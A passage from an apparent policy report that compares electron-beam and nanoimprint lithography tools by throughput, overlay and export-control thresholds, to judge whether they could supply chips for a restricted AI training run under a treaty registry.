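KLA-Tencor, an American maker of inspection equipment, ran a programme called Reflective Electron Beam Lithography (REBL). It bounced one broad beam off a chip covered in about a million tiny metal pads, instead of splitting a beam with holes. Pads at a small negative voltage reflected electrons towards the wafer, while pads near zero absorbed them. The pattern scrolled across the chip in step with the moving wafer, so many pads in turn exposed each point and a single dead pad did little harm.

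DARPA, the American defence research agency, supported the work with more than $100 million, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-beam Sees The Light*. Its contract aimed for five to seven wafers per hour at 45 nm half-pitch. KLA-Tencor then set a much harder goal for commercial chipmaking, 100 wafers per hour at 16 nm (Freed, Gubiotti and colleagues, 2012, *Reflective electron-beam lithography performance for the 10nm logic node*).

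The change of target shows how Tennant's law affects a real design. In *REBL*, McCord, Petric and colleagues explain that limiting blur at 16 nm required smaller pixels and less current, so they needed more columns (the tubes of lenses that focus the electrons) to maintain throughput. One proposal put 36 columns over six wafers. A column of this generation carried perhaps 1 to 4 µA, so 36 would deliver 36 to 144 µA, enough for about two to seven passes per hour at 100 microcoulombs per cm². Reaching 100 passes per hour would take between 14 and 55 such machines.

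Burn Lin, a vice president of research at TSMC, nevertheless argued in SPIE's *Multiple-electron-beam direct-write comes of age* that the technique could be economical. A column would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, compared with tens of millions for a scanner's optics. He expected better overlay than scanners achieve, because a direct writer has no mask errors and can correct the beam's position as it writes.

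Nobody tested that expectation in production. KLA-Tencor built an alpha REBL tool, an early machine for in-house trials, with more than a million beams. Around 2014, Semiconductor Engineering, citing several sources, reported that the company was leaving the field to focus on inspection. KLA-Tencor declined to comment. Public sources give no measured overlay for REBL and no time to write a complete wafer.

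### IMS and the turn to masks

IMS Nanofabrication, in Vienna, also set out to write wafers but chose to write masks instead. Its machine passes one broad beam through a plate with 262,144 holes, switches each of the resulting beams separately, and shrinks the array 200-fold onto the mask. The beams are 20 nm wide and share a single column. Since up to 16 beams contribute to each point, the machine can tolerate as many as 100 defective ones.

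The first version, in 2011, drew lines at 24 nm half-pitch with a blur of about 5 nm. The production design carries a current of at most 1 µA, which Platzgummer and colleagues considered enough to write a leading-edge mask in ten hours at 100 microcoulombs per cm². SPIE's *A multibeam mask writer for nodes of 11nm or less* gives a beam placement accuracy of 2.5 nm.

IMS began selling the machines for volume production in 2016, and mask shops have since used the second generation to make EUV masks for 7, 5 and 3 nm chips. IMS's newest model has close to 600,000 beams. NuFlare, a Japanese competitor, sells a machine with about 250,000.

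| | Mapper | KLA-Tencor (REBL) | IMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beams in the best machine built | 65,000 | over 1 million | 262,144, later close to 600,000 |
| Target | over 10 wafers per hour, later 100 from ten machines | 100 wafers per hour | one mask in under 10 hours |
| Achieved | about 0.7 wafers per hour | not published | target met in production |
| Accuracy | overlay of 15 to 25 nm | not published | placement of 2.5 nm on the mask |
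| Outcome | bankrupt in 2018, assets to ASML | reportedly abandoned around 2014 | standard tool for EUV masks |

### Why the same beams worked for masks and not for wafers

The difference in area explains most of it. At an optical mask's fourfold scale, a full field covers about 135 cm², and the writer draws each mask once. For the training run described earlier, a fab with twenty critical-layer passes per wafer would need about twenty masks, or 2,700 cm² of writing. Writing the same layers directly onto 1,030 wafers would cover 14.6 million cm², more than 5,000 times as much. A mask writer that takes ten hours per mask would finish the masks in just over a week, but at the same rate per unit area it would need more than a century to write the wafers.

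The mask pattern's fourfold size also makes accurate placement easier, because the scanner's lens shrinks placement errors along with the pattern. An error of 2.5 nm on the mask becomes about 0.6 nm on the wafer. Unlike a mask blank, a wafer arrives with an earlier layer to line up with, which another machine printed and heat has since distorted.

Mask shops also had an urgent reason to buy. Semiconductor Engineering cites an industry survey that found write times had been rising by about 25% a year since 2011, and that the slowest mask of 2013 took 60 hours. The only alternative was the existing shaped-beam writers, so a machine that wrote a mask in ten hours was a great improvement. A wafer writer, however, had to compete with immersion scanners that finish a wafer in seconds and, later, with EUV.

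The technical gap was equally wide. A mask writer needs a current of about 1 µA and a data path of 120 gigabits per second. Platzgummer and colleagues thought 100 wafers per hour was possible, though a great challenge, if designers shrank the columns until 50 to 100 fitted over one wafer and grouped 10 to 20 such machines. Mapper's design needed about 800 times IMS's data rate, assuming one bit per pixel, to write only about fifteen wafers an hour.

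A real machine also takes longer than the formula predicts. A NuFlare writer released in 2022 carries 2.1 µA and takes 8.7 hours to write a mask at 150 microcoulombs per cm². Delivering the charge takes only about 2.7 of those hours.

### What is left for wafers

de Boer (2023), in *Multi e-beam direct write*, treats the mask problem as solved and asks whether multi-beam machines could also serve factories that make few wafers of each design, for which EUV is too expensive. A G. de Boer also signed Mapper's 2008 paper. The article compares the two main electron-beam candidates by their claimed throughput, the roughness of their lines, the fineness of the grid on which they place edges, and their room to grow.

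The published figures for Mapper's low-voltage design and IMS's high-voltage design differ on those four criteria. Mapper's machine wrote a wafer in about 85 minutes, while an IMS mask writer at ten hours per mask would need more than two days for the same area. But Mapper's lines had about 5 nm of roughness, and its 2008 design placed edges on a 2.25 nm grid, whereas IMS demonstrated steps of 0.1 nm. Mapper's roadmap called for 1.6 million and then 5.2 million beams, with more than 5,000 wafers a month from each machine. Scaling up the IMS design requires many small columns side by side, and ten times Mapper's voltage deposits ten times the heat for the same current.

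Mapper never got past 65,000 beams, but its roadmap was ambitious by treaty standards. Five thousand wafers a month, or about ten passes per hour in a machine that runs 70% of the time, is nearly three times what the training run needs.

In 2025 a Texas company, SecureFoundry (2025), announced a wafer writer with 65,000 parallel beams, the same number as Mapper's, based on "a proven architecture originally pioneered in Europe". The announcement does not name Mapper, but the beam count and European origin suggest that the machine uses its design. In trials the machine patterned a 100 mm wafer in 15 minutes. A 300 mm wafer has nine times the area, so it would take about two and a quarter hours, or 0.44 passes per hour, if the time scales with area. That is longer than the 85 minutes Mapper reported in 2017.

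SecureFoundry says the tool is optimised for processes between 22 and 65 nm and has published no overlay or defect figure. It offers the machine for prototypes, defence chips and other small orders, and Emanuel, Choi and colleagues, from the company and the University of Connecticut, likewise describe a direct writer for prototyping and low-volume production. Neither account suggests that the speed or accuracy of wafer writing has moved much since Mapper closed. (Multibeam, a Californian company with a new wafer writer of its own, uses fewer and larger columns.)

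### The best wafer writer against the required speed

The FLX-1200 remains the fastest wafer writer with published test results. At 0.7 passes per hour and 70% uptime, it would complete about 4,300 passes a year, enough for 215 wafers with twenty critical layers each. At a 50% yield, those wafers would provide about 6,800 H100-sized dies, a fifth of the number needed for the training run, so five machines could make them all in a year. Meeting the Huawei target would take more than 230 machines.

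That calculation wrongly assumes the machine could print the layers. Its 42 nm half-pitch is coarser than the 38 nm that Nikon's immersion scanner prints 400 times as fast. The tightest wiring has a half-pitch of about 20 nm in a 7 nm process and about 14 nm in a 5 nm process. Tennant's law gives a rough estimate of the same technology's speed at those sizes. The middle column below assumes that designers add beams in proportion to the number of spots, so speed falls with the cube of the resolution. The right-hand column applies the law's full fifth power.

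| Half-pitch | Passes per hour, cube | Passes per hour, fifth power |
|---|---|---|
| 42 nm (as tested) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 20 nm | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 14 nm | 0.03 | 0.003 |

The training run would then need between 45 and 200 machines at 20 nm, and over a hundred at 14 nm even under the more favorable assumption. A single machine is enough in every row only for the smallest regulated cluster, which needs 0.003 passes per hour. These estimates are crude, since nobody has shown that Mapper's lenses could focus a spot fine enough for either size.

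Overlay is the harder obstacle. The FLX-1200's best overlay was 15 nm, about four times the 3.5 nm limit for 7 nm logic and six times the 2.5 nm limit for 5 nm. By Sreenivasan's rule, 15 nm suits features no finer than about 60 nm, so it was too coarse even for the machine's own 42 nm lines. Writing more slowly would not help, because the error came largely from matching the scanner and tracking the stage. Printing every critical layer on one writer might help, as with Canon's tool, but Mapper published no single-machine overlay figures to show how much.

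## Multibeam's MBX-300 and electron beams for only part of a chip

Mapper's machine could not place every feature of a fine layer over a scanner-printed layer as accurately as the job required. The Californian company Multibeam sells electron-beam writers for jobs that tolerate larger overlay errors or need the beam on only a small part of the wafer. David Lam, who had earlier founded the equipment maker Lam Research, started Multibeam in 2010. Its second-generation range, the MBX, came out in mid-2026 and includes the MBX-300 for 300 mm wafers.

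### Many columns with one beam each

Multibeam spreads complete miniature columns over the whole wafer, each with its own source, lenses and single beam, whereas Mapper packed all its beams into one narrow slit. Lapedus reports about 18 columns, and Multibeam's *5 Facts About MEBL You May Not Know* gives a range of 9 to 25, depending on wafer size. With 18 columns over a 300 mm wafer, each writes about 39 cm², the area of four or five scanner fields. Beams this far apart do not repel one another, so extra columns add current without increasing blur.

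In *Multiple Columns for High Throughput Complementary E-Beam Lithography (CEBL)* (2012), Liu, Tran and colleagues explained the writing method using a larger design with 88 columns. The columns stay still while a stage moves the wafer back and forth beneath them at about 30 mm per second, and the beams write in strips 0.1 mm wide. Within each strip, deflectors steer the beam to the features that need exposing and skip the blank areas. A column therefore finishes a sparse layer sooner than a dense one, which Mapper's sweeping beams could not do.

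### Published and unpublished figures

Multibeam's *MBX-300* product page gives no figures for speed or overlay. Multibeam's *Our Products* page lists specifications for the whole MBX range, which the table shows alongside the public information about the earlier tool.

| | Earlier 200 mm tool | MBX range |
|---|---|---|
| Finest feature | 80 nm, or below 50 nm | 30 nm isolated, 50 nm in dense patterns |
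| Wafers | 200 mm | 150, 200 and 300 mm, and 310 mm panels |
| Overlay | none found | typically below 30% of line width |
| Passes per hour, per writing chamber | none found | 1 to 2, or up to 25 for chip identity codes |
| Defect density | none found | none found |

Lapedus gives the earlier tool's resolution as 80 nm, while its first buyer, the American chipmaker SkyWater (2024), called it the only production tool that could print below 50 nm on 200 mm wafers. When the tool came out, Clarke reported in *Multibeam brings back e-beam lithography, Skywater buys in* that Multibeam had not disclosed the tool's finest resolution or number of beams.

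Multibeam has not released the MBX's beam current, or the dose and pattern behind its throughput figures. It gives overlay only as a share of line width, which works out at 15 nm for 50 nm lines. That equals the FLX-1200's best result and is far too coarse for 7 nm logic. For an isolated 30 nm line it would be 9 nm. Lapedus writes that the machine is not really meant for leading-edge logic and memory, so it does not need tighter overlay.

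The claimed speed of one to two wafers an hour is plausible. It is 30 to 60 times what Mapper credited to a traditional single-beam writer, and Multibeam claims on its product page that its systems are 10 to 1,000 times as productive as conventional electron-beam machines. A system can have up to three chambers, although the specification page also lists a maximum of two. A single-chamber machine takes up about 27 m² including its service area, and Multibeam says the building needs no special temperature or vibration control, so a small site could house one.

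### What the silicon carbide study measured

The best evidence not produced by Multibeam alone comes from *Use of E-Beam Lithography to Optimize Lithography Patterning on SiC Wafers* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which has five authors from Multibeam and three from the University of Arkansas. The team tested a Multibeam system for making power electronics from silicon carbide, a hard material whose wafers tend to warp.

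The warping is a problem for optical machines because they keep a pattern in focus over only a small range of heights. The team's test wafer varied in height by 45 micrometres. The Multibeam system mapped the surface and refocused each beam as it wrote. Lines meant to be 200 nm wide measured between 195 and 201 nm. On another wafer, with steps 5 micrometres high, lines had the same width at the top and bottom of a step.

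This confirms that the columns hold focus on uneven wafers, which matters in packaging too. It provides little evidence about advanced logic. The edge roughness on the first wafer was 6.7 nm, which is harmless on a 200 nm line but about half the width of the 14 nm lines in 5 nm chips. The team also shows 30 nm lines and 36 nm holes, but does not describe the conditions. The team did not measure overlay, throughput or defects.

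### Buyers and funding

SkyWater received its machine in 2024 for a 200 mm fab in Minnesota. The company planned to use it for identity codes that expose counterfeit chips, for image-sensor circuits too large for one scanner field, and for the curved shapes that guide light in photonic chips. The US Department of Defense has also paid for development. Silicon Semiconductor's *Multibeam to Develop Full-Wafer, All-Maskless Patterning at 45 nm* describes a $38 million contract to write the wiring layers of chips from the 45 nm generation and older without masks.

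In July 2026 Multibeam (2026) announced its first order from Taiwan. National Tsing Hua University will receive a system in 2027 and use it for research and for joint projects with Taiwanese chipmakers, mainly on packaging. Burn Lin, who argued while at TSMC that KLA-Tencor's wafer writer could be economical, is now a professor at the university.

Multibeam (2026) put its recent funding at up to $205 million: $50 million from investors, $15 million in venture debt and up to $140 million from the US government. Onto Innovation and the venture arm of Lam Research led the first $31 million of the investors' round, according to Converge Digest's *Multibeam Raises $31M for its Expand E-Beam Lithography*. The government money, about two-thirds of the total, is backed only by a letter of intent. The Department of Commerce (2026) says that it must still approve a final award, that it will take a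 minority stake in return, and that the money is intended for packaging technology.

### Writing only the cuts

Chipmakers without EUV can already make lines finer than their scanners print. An immersion scanner prints parallel lines 40 nm wide, the fab coats their sides with a thin film, and an etch removes everything except that film, leaving twice as many lines, each about 20 nm wide. These lines run unbroken across the chip, so the fab has to cut them in the right places to make a circuit. According to Liu and colleagues, cutting lines at this spacing takes four exposures on an immersion scanner or one on an EUV machine. Yan Borodovsky of Intel suggested in 2010 that an electron beam could write the cuts instead, and Lam proposed using many electron-beam columns.

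Liu and colleagues found that the cuts the beam has to write covered only about 3% of the area in a sample of a real logic design with 16 nm lines. Of the sample's 37 cuts, 28 lay along two lines, so the beam could move from one cut to the next without switching off and settling each time. From this they calculated the speed of the 88-column design at several cut sizes.

| Cut width | Dose, µC/cm² | Current per column | Passes per hour |
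|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 20 | 15 nA | 7.7 |
| 32 nm | 40 | 18 nA | 4.9 |
| 28 nm | 60 | 21 nA | 3.9 |
| 20 nm | 80 | 24 nA | 3.1 |
| 16 nm | 100 | 27 nA | 2.5 |

The dose rises to keep random variation in the number of electrons per cut at 2.5% or less. Even so, speed falls only threefold from 45 to 16 nm, whereas the fifth power in Tennant's law implies a fall of more than 170 times. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, raising the voltage from 5 to 25 kilovolts avoids the steeper fall by letting each column focus more current into a smaller spot. The MBX runs at 5 kilovolts, so this effect has not been tested on any machine on sale.

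The 20 nm row suits the tightest wiring of a 7 nm process. At 3.1 passes per hour and 70% uptime, one 88-column machine could write 18 cut layers on each of the 1,030 wafers that the training run needs, which is more than the dozen or so most critical layers of a 7 nm chip. A machine with 18 columns of the same quality would make about 0.7 passes per hour, enough for four cut layers per wafer. Each pass would save a chipmaker like SMIC up to four scanner exposures and the defects they bring.

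Cuts are also easier to place than whole patterns. The 16 nm lines in the sample have 16 by 32 nm cuts. If the long side lies across the line, the cut can be off by 8 nm before it leaves part of the line intact or damages the next one. A 20 nm line with a cut in the same proportions would tolerate 10 nm, about twice what Sreenivasan's rule allows, though rough edges and uneven cut sizes reduce that margin.

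The MBX is therefore closer to being able to cut 7 nm wiring than to being able to print a critical layer. It still falls short because cuts on neighbouring lines would be closer together than its 50 nm limit for dense patterns, and its implied overlay of 9 nm would use up nearly the whole margin.

Defects are the larger unknown. An H100-sized die with 3% of its area in such cuts has nearly 50 billion of them on one layer, and each missed cut leaves two wires joined that should be separate. To stay within 0.01 fatal flaws per cm², the electron-beam writer would have to miss fewer than two cuts per trillion. Liu and colleagues discuss how random variation changes the size of a cut, but not how often a cut would fail to print.

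### Writing only the wiring between chiplets

An advanced package joins several dies through an interposer, a slab carrying fine wiring between them. If the interposer is larger than a scanner's field, the scanner has to stitch together several exposures. Dies also shift slightly during placement, and a fixed mask cannot adjust for the shift. An electron-beam writer can write across field boundaries and adjust its design file for each package. A Multibeam article in Chip Scale Review (2024) proposes pairing the electron-beam writer with software from Deca Technologies that adapts the pattern in this way.

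Multibeam says that it can consistently write packaging wires 200 nm wide. At that width its overlay specification allows an error of up to 60 nm, and the lines in the silicon carbide study show that the columns can draw wires this narrow. Packaging wires therefore fit the machine's published figures, unlike the critical layers of a chip. Multibeam (2026) claims that the denser connections would cut the power used between chips more than tenfold, but it has not published measurements to support this. It says that the government-backed project will first target AI and high-performance computing.

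A violator who turned to chiplets would need more packaging. If each of the training run's 32,500 accelerators needs an interposer three scanner fields in area, about 14 fit on a 300 mm wafer, and the run needs some 2,300 interposer wafers. With four fine wiring layers on each wafer and no losses, the electron-beam writer has to sustain about 1.5 passes per hour. A single MBX chamber could do that if the advertised rate of one to two wafers an hour holds for this kind of pattern.

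A registry need not worry much about this, however. Ordinary scanners that resolve 110 nm already print wires of this width on hundreds of wafers an hour, and the violator in the earlier calculation needs such a scanner anyway. Blais and Yeap (2024), whose company supplies Multibeam's software, still write in *Synopsys and Multibeam Accelerate Innovation with First Production-Ready E-Beam Lithography System* that masks remain relatively cost-effective at very high volumes. The electron beam allows larger interposers and faster design changes, which help a developer more than a violator who wants thousands of identical packages.

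### One machine, many throughputs

Writing time is dose times exposed area divided by beam current, as before, so it falls in proportion to the share of the wafer that the beam has to expose. Take the 88-column design with 25 nanoamperes per column, or 2.2 µA in all. (Liu and colleagues print "2.2 mA", but their writing times match the smaller figure.) With a resist that needs 100 µC/cm²:

30% of the wafer: 0.30 × 707 × 100 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 9,600 seconds, or 161 minutes

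5% of the wafer: 0.05 × 707 × 100 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 1,600 seconds, or 27 minutes

The sparser pattern takes a sixth of the time to write on the same machine. If loading and aligning a wafer takes two minutes, throughput rises from 0.37 to 2.1 passes per hour, a factor of 5.6 instead of six. With a resist five times as sensitive, those two minutes are a larger share of the total time, and the factor drops to 4.6.

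Multibeam's own range of 1 to 25 wafers an hour probably reflects the same effect, since an identity code covers a tiny part of each chip. The typical figure may also assume a sparse pattern or a fast resist. If each of the MBX's 18 columns carries the 15 nanoamperes that Liu and colleagues assumed at 5 kilovolts, and the resist needs only 20 µC/cm², the machine can expose about 7% of a wafer in an hour. At 100 µC/cm², the 30% pattern would take about 22 hours per wafer. Today's columns may carry much more current, but Multibeam has not published the figure.

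An owner could therefore give several truthful throughputs for one MBX chamber, some above the 3.4 passes per hour that the training run requires and some far below. Beam current depends on the machine, but dose depends on the resist and exposed area depends on the chip design, so a registration threshold for such tools has to specify a reference pattern and a dose. A dense pattern alone would be a poor reference, because the 88-column design would manage only 0.37 passes per hour on the 30% pattern but about three on the 20 nm cuts that a violator with immersion scanners would want it for.

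## Two Chinese tools announced by line width

In August 2025, two Chinese non-optical tools became public within two weeks of each other. Prinano, a nanoimprint company in Hangzhou, announced that it had delivered its first PL-SR, the same type of machine as Canon's. The city's government then publicised Xizhi, an electron-beam writer from Zhejiang University. Reports introduced both by line width, below 10 nm for the PL-SR and 8 nm for Xizhi, so a registry that ranked tools by resolution would list them next to each other. But if the PL-SR matched Canon's speed, it would print a wafer every two or three minutes, while Xizhi would probably need more than a day per wafer.

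### What is known about the PL-SR

The machine passed its acceptance test and went to a Chinese customer on 1 August, according to EEFocus's *比肩光刻机* (2025). Prinano has not named the customer and says only that the customer makes "specialty process" chips, the industry's term for products such as sensors and power devices, which do not need the smallest transistors. Notebookcheck's *Chinese company Prinano delivers first domestic nanoimprint lithography tool* reports that production would start only after the customer had run its own tests.

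Most of Prinano's figures describe the resist. An imprint leaves a thin residual layer of hardened resist at the bottom of each recess, and the fab has to etch through it before reaching the wafer. If the layer is uneven, some lines come out wider than others. On the PL-SR, the layer averages less than 10 nm thick and varies by less than 2 nm, and the tool can print features more than seven times as tall as they are wide. Tom's Hardware's *China-based firm delivers its first chipmaking tool that stamps nanoscale processor designs* compares the 2 nm variation with the 1 to 2 nm variation in line width on an EUV scanner. The comparison is loose because film thickness and line width are different quantities.

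Prinano gives no overlay figure for its tool. Tom's Hardware found only a remark in Prinano's white paper that the industry requires overlay below 10 nm and, in future, close to 1 nm. A Digitimes article reposted by SemiWiki presents the same numbers as Prinano's own goals. If the company has not reached overlay below 10 nm, the tool's overlay is at least 10 nm, nearly three times the 3.5 nm limit for 7 nm logic. By Sreenivasan's rule, 10 nm is good enough only for features with a half-pitch above 40 nm, which immersion scanners already print.

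Throughput is equally uncertain (van Gerven, 2025, *China's Prinano delivers first domestic nanoimprint litho tool*). Tom's Hardware says that imprinting fine features is limited to tens of wafers an hour, but this is a judgement about the method in general, and some imprint steppers are much slower. The American company Nanonex's NX-3000 takes just under 70 seconds per field, according to Abachy's *Nanonex Nanoimprintor Family*, compared with about 1.3 seconds for Canon's machine. On the assumptions that gave Canon's machine 25 passes per hour, the NX-3000 would make about 0.5 passes per hour.

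The training run of 10^26 operations needs 3.4 passes per hour, which a single-station stepper can reach if each field takes less than about ten seconds. The PL-SR is probably that fast, because Prinano designed it to compete with Canon's tool, but the published figures are also consistent with a slower machine.

Field size also matters. TrendForce's *China's Prinano Delivers First Homegrown Nanoimprint Lithography Machine, Challenging Canon* (2025) says that the tool can join imprints to cover areas from 20 mm square to a whole 300 mm wafer. If one field is 20 mm square, it could hold four 1 cm² chiplets, but the tool would have to join several imprints to make an H100-sized die.

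### What is known about Xizhi

Hangzhou Municipal Government's *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (2025) credits Xizhi, named after the calligrapher Wang Xizhi, to the university's Yuhang Quantum Research Institute. It describes a 100-kilovolt writer for quantum chips and early semiconductor research, where designers often change their patterns. It says both that the machine is entering a testing phase and that it is already on the market. TrendForce's *China Unveiled its First Commercial Electron Beam Lithography Machine* (2025) adds that a client has tested it on site and that several research institutions are in talks, but names no buyer.

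Its 8 nm line width is ordinary for a laboratory writer. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Electron Beam Direct Write Lithography System (EBL)* lists 8 nm or less for a machine the university already owns, and the University of Southampton's *Electron beam lithography facility* lists features below 10 nm.

The other published figure is an accuracy of 0.6 nm. PhoneArena's *China introduces its first domestically made e-beam lithography machine* calls it positioning accuracy, which is different from overlay. A Tsinghua University purchase specification for another 100-kilovolt writer requires a stage that measures its position to better than 1 nm, but allows overlay errors of up to 15 nm. Shanghai Jiao Tong University gives an overlay of 12 nm for its writer. If Xizhi is similar, its overlay error is at least twenty times its advertised accuracy. Anyone who took 0.6 nm for overlay would rank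 Xizhi ahead of ASML's NXT:2000i scanner, which is rated at 1.4 nm.

Hangzhou's announcement gives no wafer size, beam current or writing time. Southampton's writer has a beam current of up to 200 nanoamperes, twice the maximum in the Tsinghua specification. At that current, the earlier pattern (30% of a 300 mm wafer at 100 microcoulombs per cm²) takes about 29 hours, or 0.03 passes per hour, excluding stage movement. For a spot 3 nm across, the Tsinghua specification requires only 1 nanoampere or more, and at 1 nanoampere the same wafer takes eight months. Xizhi therefore almost certainly needs different settings to write 8 nm lines and to reach its best speed.

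In *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, also treats the machine as a research tool. It warns that Chinese universities, firms and local governments have strong incentives to exaggerate, because good news brings them recognition and money from Beijing. Even so, it calls Xizhi a real step forward for Chinese laboratories that export controls had cut off from such tools.

The table sets out the public information on both machines.

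| | PL-SR | Xizhi |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Prinano | Yuhang Quantum Research Institute, Zhejiang University |
| Finest line | below 10 nm | 8 nm |
| Accuracy | no figure, below 10 nm as a goal | 0.6 nm, probably positioning |
| Wafer size | 300 mm | no figure |
| Stated uses | memory, microdisplays, silicon photonics, packaging | quantum chips, semiconductor research |
| Customer | one, unnamed | none named |
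| Throughput | no figure | no figure |
| Overlay on product wafers | no figure | no figure |
| Defect density | no figure | no figure |

### From line width to chip generation

The PL-SR prints lines below 10 nm, narrower than the 14 nm lines that Canon links with 5 nm chips. TrendForce, citing the Chinese outlet ICsmart, cautions that this does not mean the PL-SR can make 5 nm-class logic. ICsmart considers the machine better suited to flash memory, whose patterns are simpler.

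Prinano's own list of uses supports the warning. The company says it has completed initial validation for memory, microdisplays, photonics and packaging, but does not list processors. Tom's Hardware points out that these products consist mostly of regular structures, which tolerate flaws better than logic does.

It is also easy to turn line width into a claim about a chip generation. Digitimes reports that Prinano designed the PL-SR for "sub-10nm nodes", although the tightest wiring in a 7 nm process has lines about 20 nm wide. EEFocus credits the machine only with early development work on processes below 20 nm. Tsinghua's specification for a laboratory writer equates features below 20 nm with the 7 nm generation. That writer handles wafers of only 200 mm and its overlay may be off by 15 nm, so it could not make 7 nm chips however fast it ran.

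### Prinano's 2026 machine

We found no public report from 2026 of a second delivery, customer results or an independent test for either the PL-SR or Xizhi. Prinano has instead publicised another machine, the PL-AS, which uses air pressure to press a template onto the whole wafer at once. In June the company said it had validated mass production of photonic chips on 200 mm wafers with Shenzhen Litra Technology, at about a tenth of the cost of deep-ultraviolet lithography.

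Accounts differ on whether this involved a sale. Huxiu's *绕开DUV的中国答卷* (2026) reports that Litra paid for a machine to replace an imported scanner and received it on 5 June. Howard Liu's *Chinese start-up claims nanoimprint tech can mass-produce optical chips without ASML gear* describes only joint work on making the wafers. A treaty body would need to know which account is right, because the machine may now be in Shenzhen or still be in Hangzhou.

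Prinano's performance claims are also hard to check. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography* notes that the company disclosed no production volumes, yields, defect densities or independent validation, and Digital Today's *China produces photonic chip wafers without ASML equipment* notes that it did not disclose throughput either. TrendForce's *China's Prinano Claims 8-inch Photonic Chip Mass Production Using Nanoimprint Tech* (2026) reports that the company does not intend to compete in AI chips.

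The PL-AS also prints lines below 10 nm, but it aligns only to within about 100 nm, which by Sreenivasan's rule suits features no finer than 400 nm. DKSH's *SET* advertises another imprint machine, the NPS300, that prints features below 20 nm on wafers up to 300 mm with an overlay of 250 nm. Neither machine aligns accurately enough for the critical layers of an accelerator. Prinano could therefore describe the PL-SR and the PL-AS with the same line width, although only the PL-SR is a plausible candidate for advanced chips.

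Throughput alone would not separate them either. TrendForce relays a claim that the PL-AS has higher throughput than Canon's tool because it presses the whole wafer at once. Huxiu mentions another Chinese full-wafer process, for augmented-reality lenses, that takes under two minutes per 100 mm wafer, or more than 30 wafers an hour. A press that fast would appear to have nine times the throughput the training run needs.

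### What a declaration would need

A registry can tell the PL-SR from Xizhi with little more than the time each takes to pattern a full 300 mm wafer with a stated pattern. If the PL-SR matches Canon's 20 passes per hour per station, it is about 600 times faster than Xizhi, so a rough measurement would be enough. The owner of the PL-SR, an imprint tool, should also state the field size, the seconds per field and the number of stations. The owner of Xizhi, an electron-beam writer, should also state the number of beams, the current per beam at the claimed line width, the resist dose and the share of the wafer exposed. An inspector can then recalculate each tool's speed and spot any figure that is inconsistent with the others.

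Distinguishing the PL-SR from the PL-AS requires an overlay figure measured on wafers against a layer printed by a different machine. The declaration must state that overlay was measured this way, because "accuracy" in a brochure may refer to the stage, the beam or the template. It should also give defects per cm² from the same wafers. Prinano could supply these numbers if it has qualified the tool with a customer. A maker that has not measured them should say so, and the entry could then be provisional until an inspector watches a test run.

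The declaration should record whether an electron-beam writer makes templates, because nanoimprint tools can use them to print chips. Shanghai Jiao Tong University lists nanoimprint templates among the uses of its writer. At 1 nanoampere, exposing 30% of a 26 by 33 mm template takes about three days at the dose assumed above, so a research writer could draw the twenty masters for the training run's critical layers in two months. The obstacle would be placement accuracy. Canon's templates have features within about 1 nm of their designed positions, whereas the Tsinghua specification allows errors of up to 15 nm where neighbouring write fields meet. If Xizhi's 0.6 nm did describe placement across a whole template, the machine would matter much more to a treaty than its wafer speed suggests.

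### No outside seller to report the machine

A treaty body can learn about ASML's scanners from ASML, and Canon itself announced its sale to the Texas Institute for Electronics. Prinano and the Xizhi team are Chinese makers selling to Chinese buyers, so no foreign vendor has records of their sales. The public knows of these sales because the makers wanted publicity, which a state hiding a production line would not allow.

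The Xizhi team claims a complete domestic supply chain, but the Digitimes article describes a self-reliant chain as something Prinano plans to build. Some of Prinano's components may therefore still come from abroad, and foreign suppliers might notice its orders. Prinano makes its own resist, so inspectors would have no resist purchases to trace.

Huxiu reports that SVG Tech Group, a Suzhou company, builds imprint machines and moulds for its own use in making augmented-reality lenses. Another Chinese maker, Qingdao Tianren, produces about 30 imprint machines a year, mainly for such lenses and biological chips, and claims "precision" below 5 nm. A duty to report sales would miss SVG's machines, so the duty would have to fall on whoever builds or operates a tool, and inspectors would have to visit makers' workshops as well as fabs.

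## Export-control thresholds for imprint and electron-beam tools

Export-control lists already set numerical limits for imprint and electron-beam tools. A company needs a government licence to ship a machine that crosses one of these limits to certain countries. Exporters have to classify their machines by the limits, and regulators have amended the entries as buyers found ways around them. The lists are therefore the closest thing to a registration rule that governments have tried.

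### The 45 nm limit and the limits on beams

Some of the limits are multilateral and come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose member states agree on common lists of goods with military uses and then write them into national law. Members include the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, but not China. The American version is the Commerce Control List, first issued in its present form in 1996. The government's continuously updated online text is eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (1996). As of 12 August 2026, its entry 3B001 covers chipmaking equipment, and paragraph f of that entry covers lithography.

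| Entry | Tools covered | Limit, in the list's words |
|---|---|---|
| 3B001.f.2 | Imprint tools | "capable of production features of 45 nm or less" |
| 3B001.f.3 | Mask writers with a focused electron, ion or laser beam | "spot size smaller than 65 nm and an image placement less than 17 nm", or else "second-layer overlay error of less than 23 nm" |
| 3B001.f.4 | Direct writers with a focused electron beam | "minimum beam size equal to or smaller than 15 nm", or else "overlay error less than 27 nm" |

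The placement and overlay figures for beam tools are, by convention, averages plus three standard deviations. A note to the imprint entry lists nanoimprint, hot embossing and micro-contact printing among the methods covered.

The imprint entry depends on resolution alone, and every imprint machine with a published line width in the earlier sections meets its threshold. Canon claims 14 nm lines for its tool, Prinano claims lines below 10 nm for both of its machines, and the NPS300 prints features below 20 nm. The entry therefore puts Canon's stepper in the same class as a press that aligns only to within 250 nm.

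A direct-write tool is controlled if it has either a fine beam or good overlay. The overlay limit of 27 nm is lenient, at nearly eight times the 3.5 nm limit for 7 nm logic. By Sreenivasan's rule, a 27 nm error suits features with a half-pitch above 108 nm. Mapper's FLX-1200 meets the overlay criterion, with an error of 15 nm. JEOL's laboratory writer meets the beam criterion, with a beam a few nanometres across. Xizhi almost certainly does too, since it could not write 8 nm lines with a beam wider than the 15 nm limit. The FLX-1200 wrote wafers more than twenty times as fast as a typical laboratory writer, but the list classifies both the same way.

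Writers that meet neither test still fall under 3B991, a catch-all entry that the United States controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. A writer falls under that entry if it has any one of several features, including electrostatic beam deflection, which most writers use.

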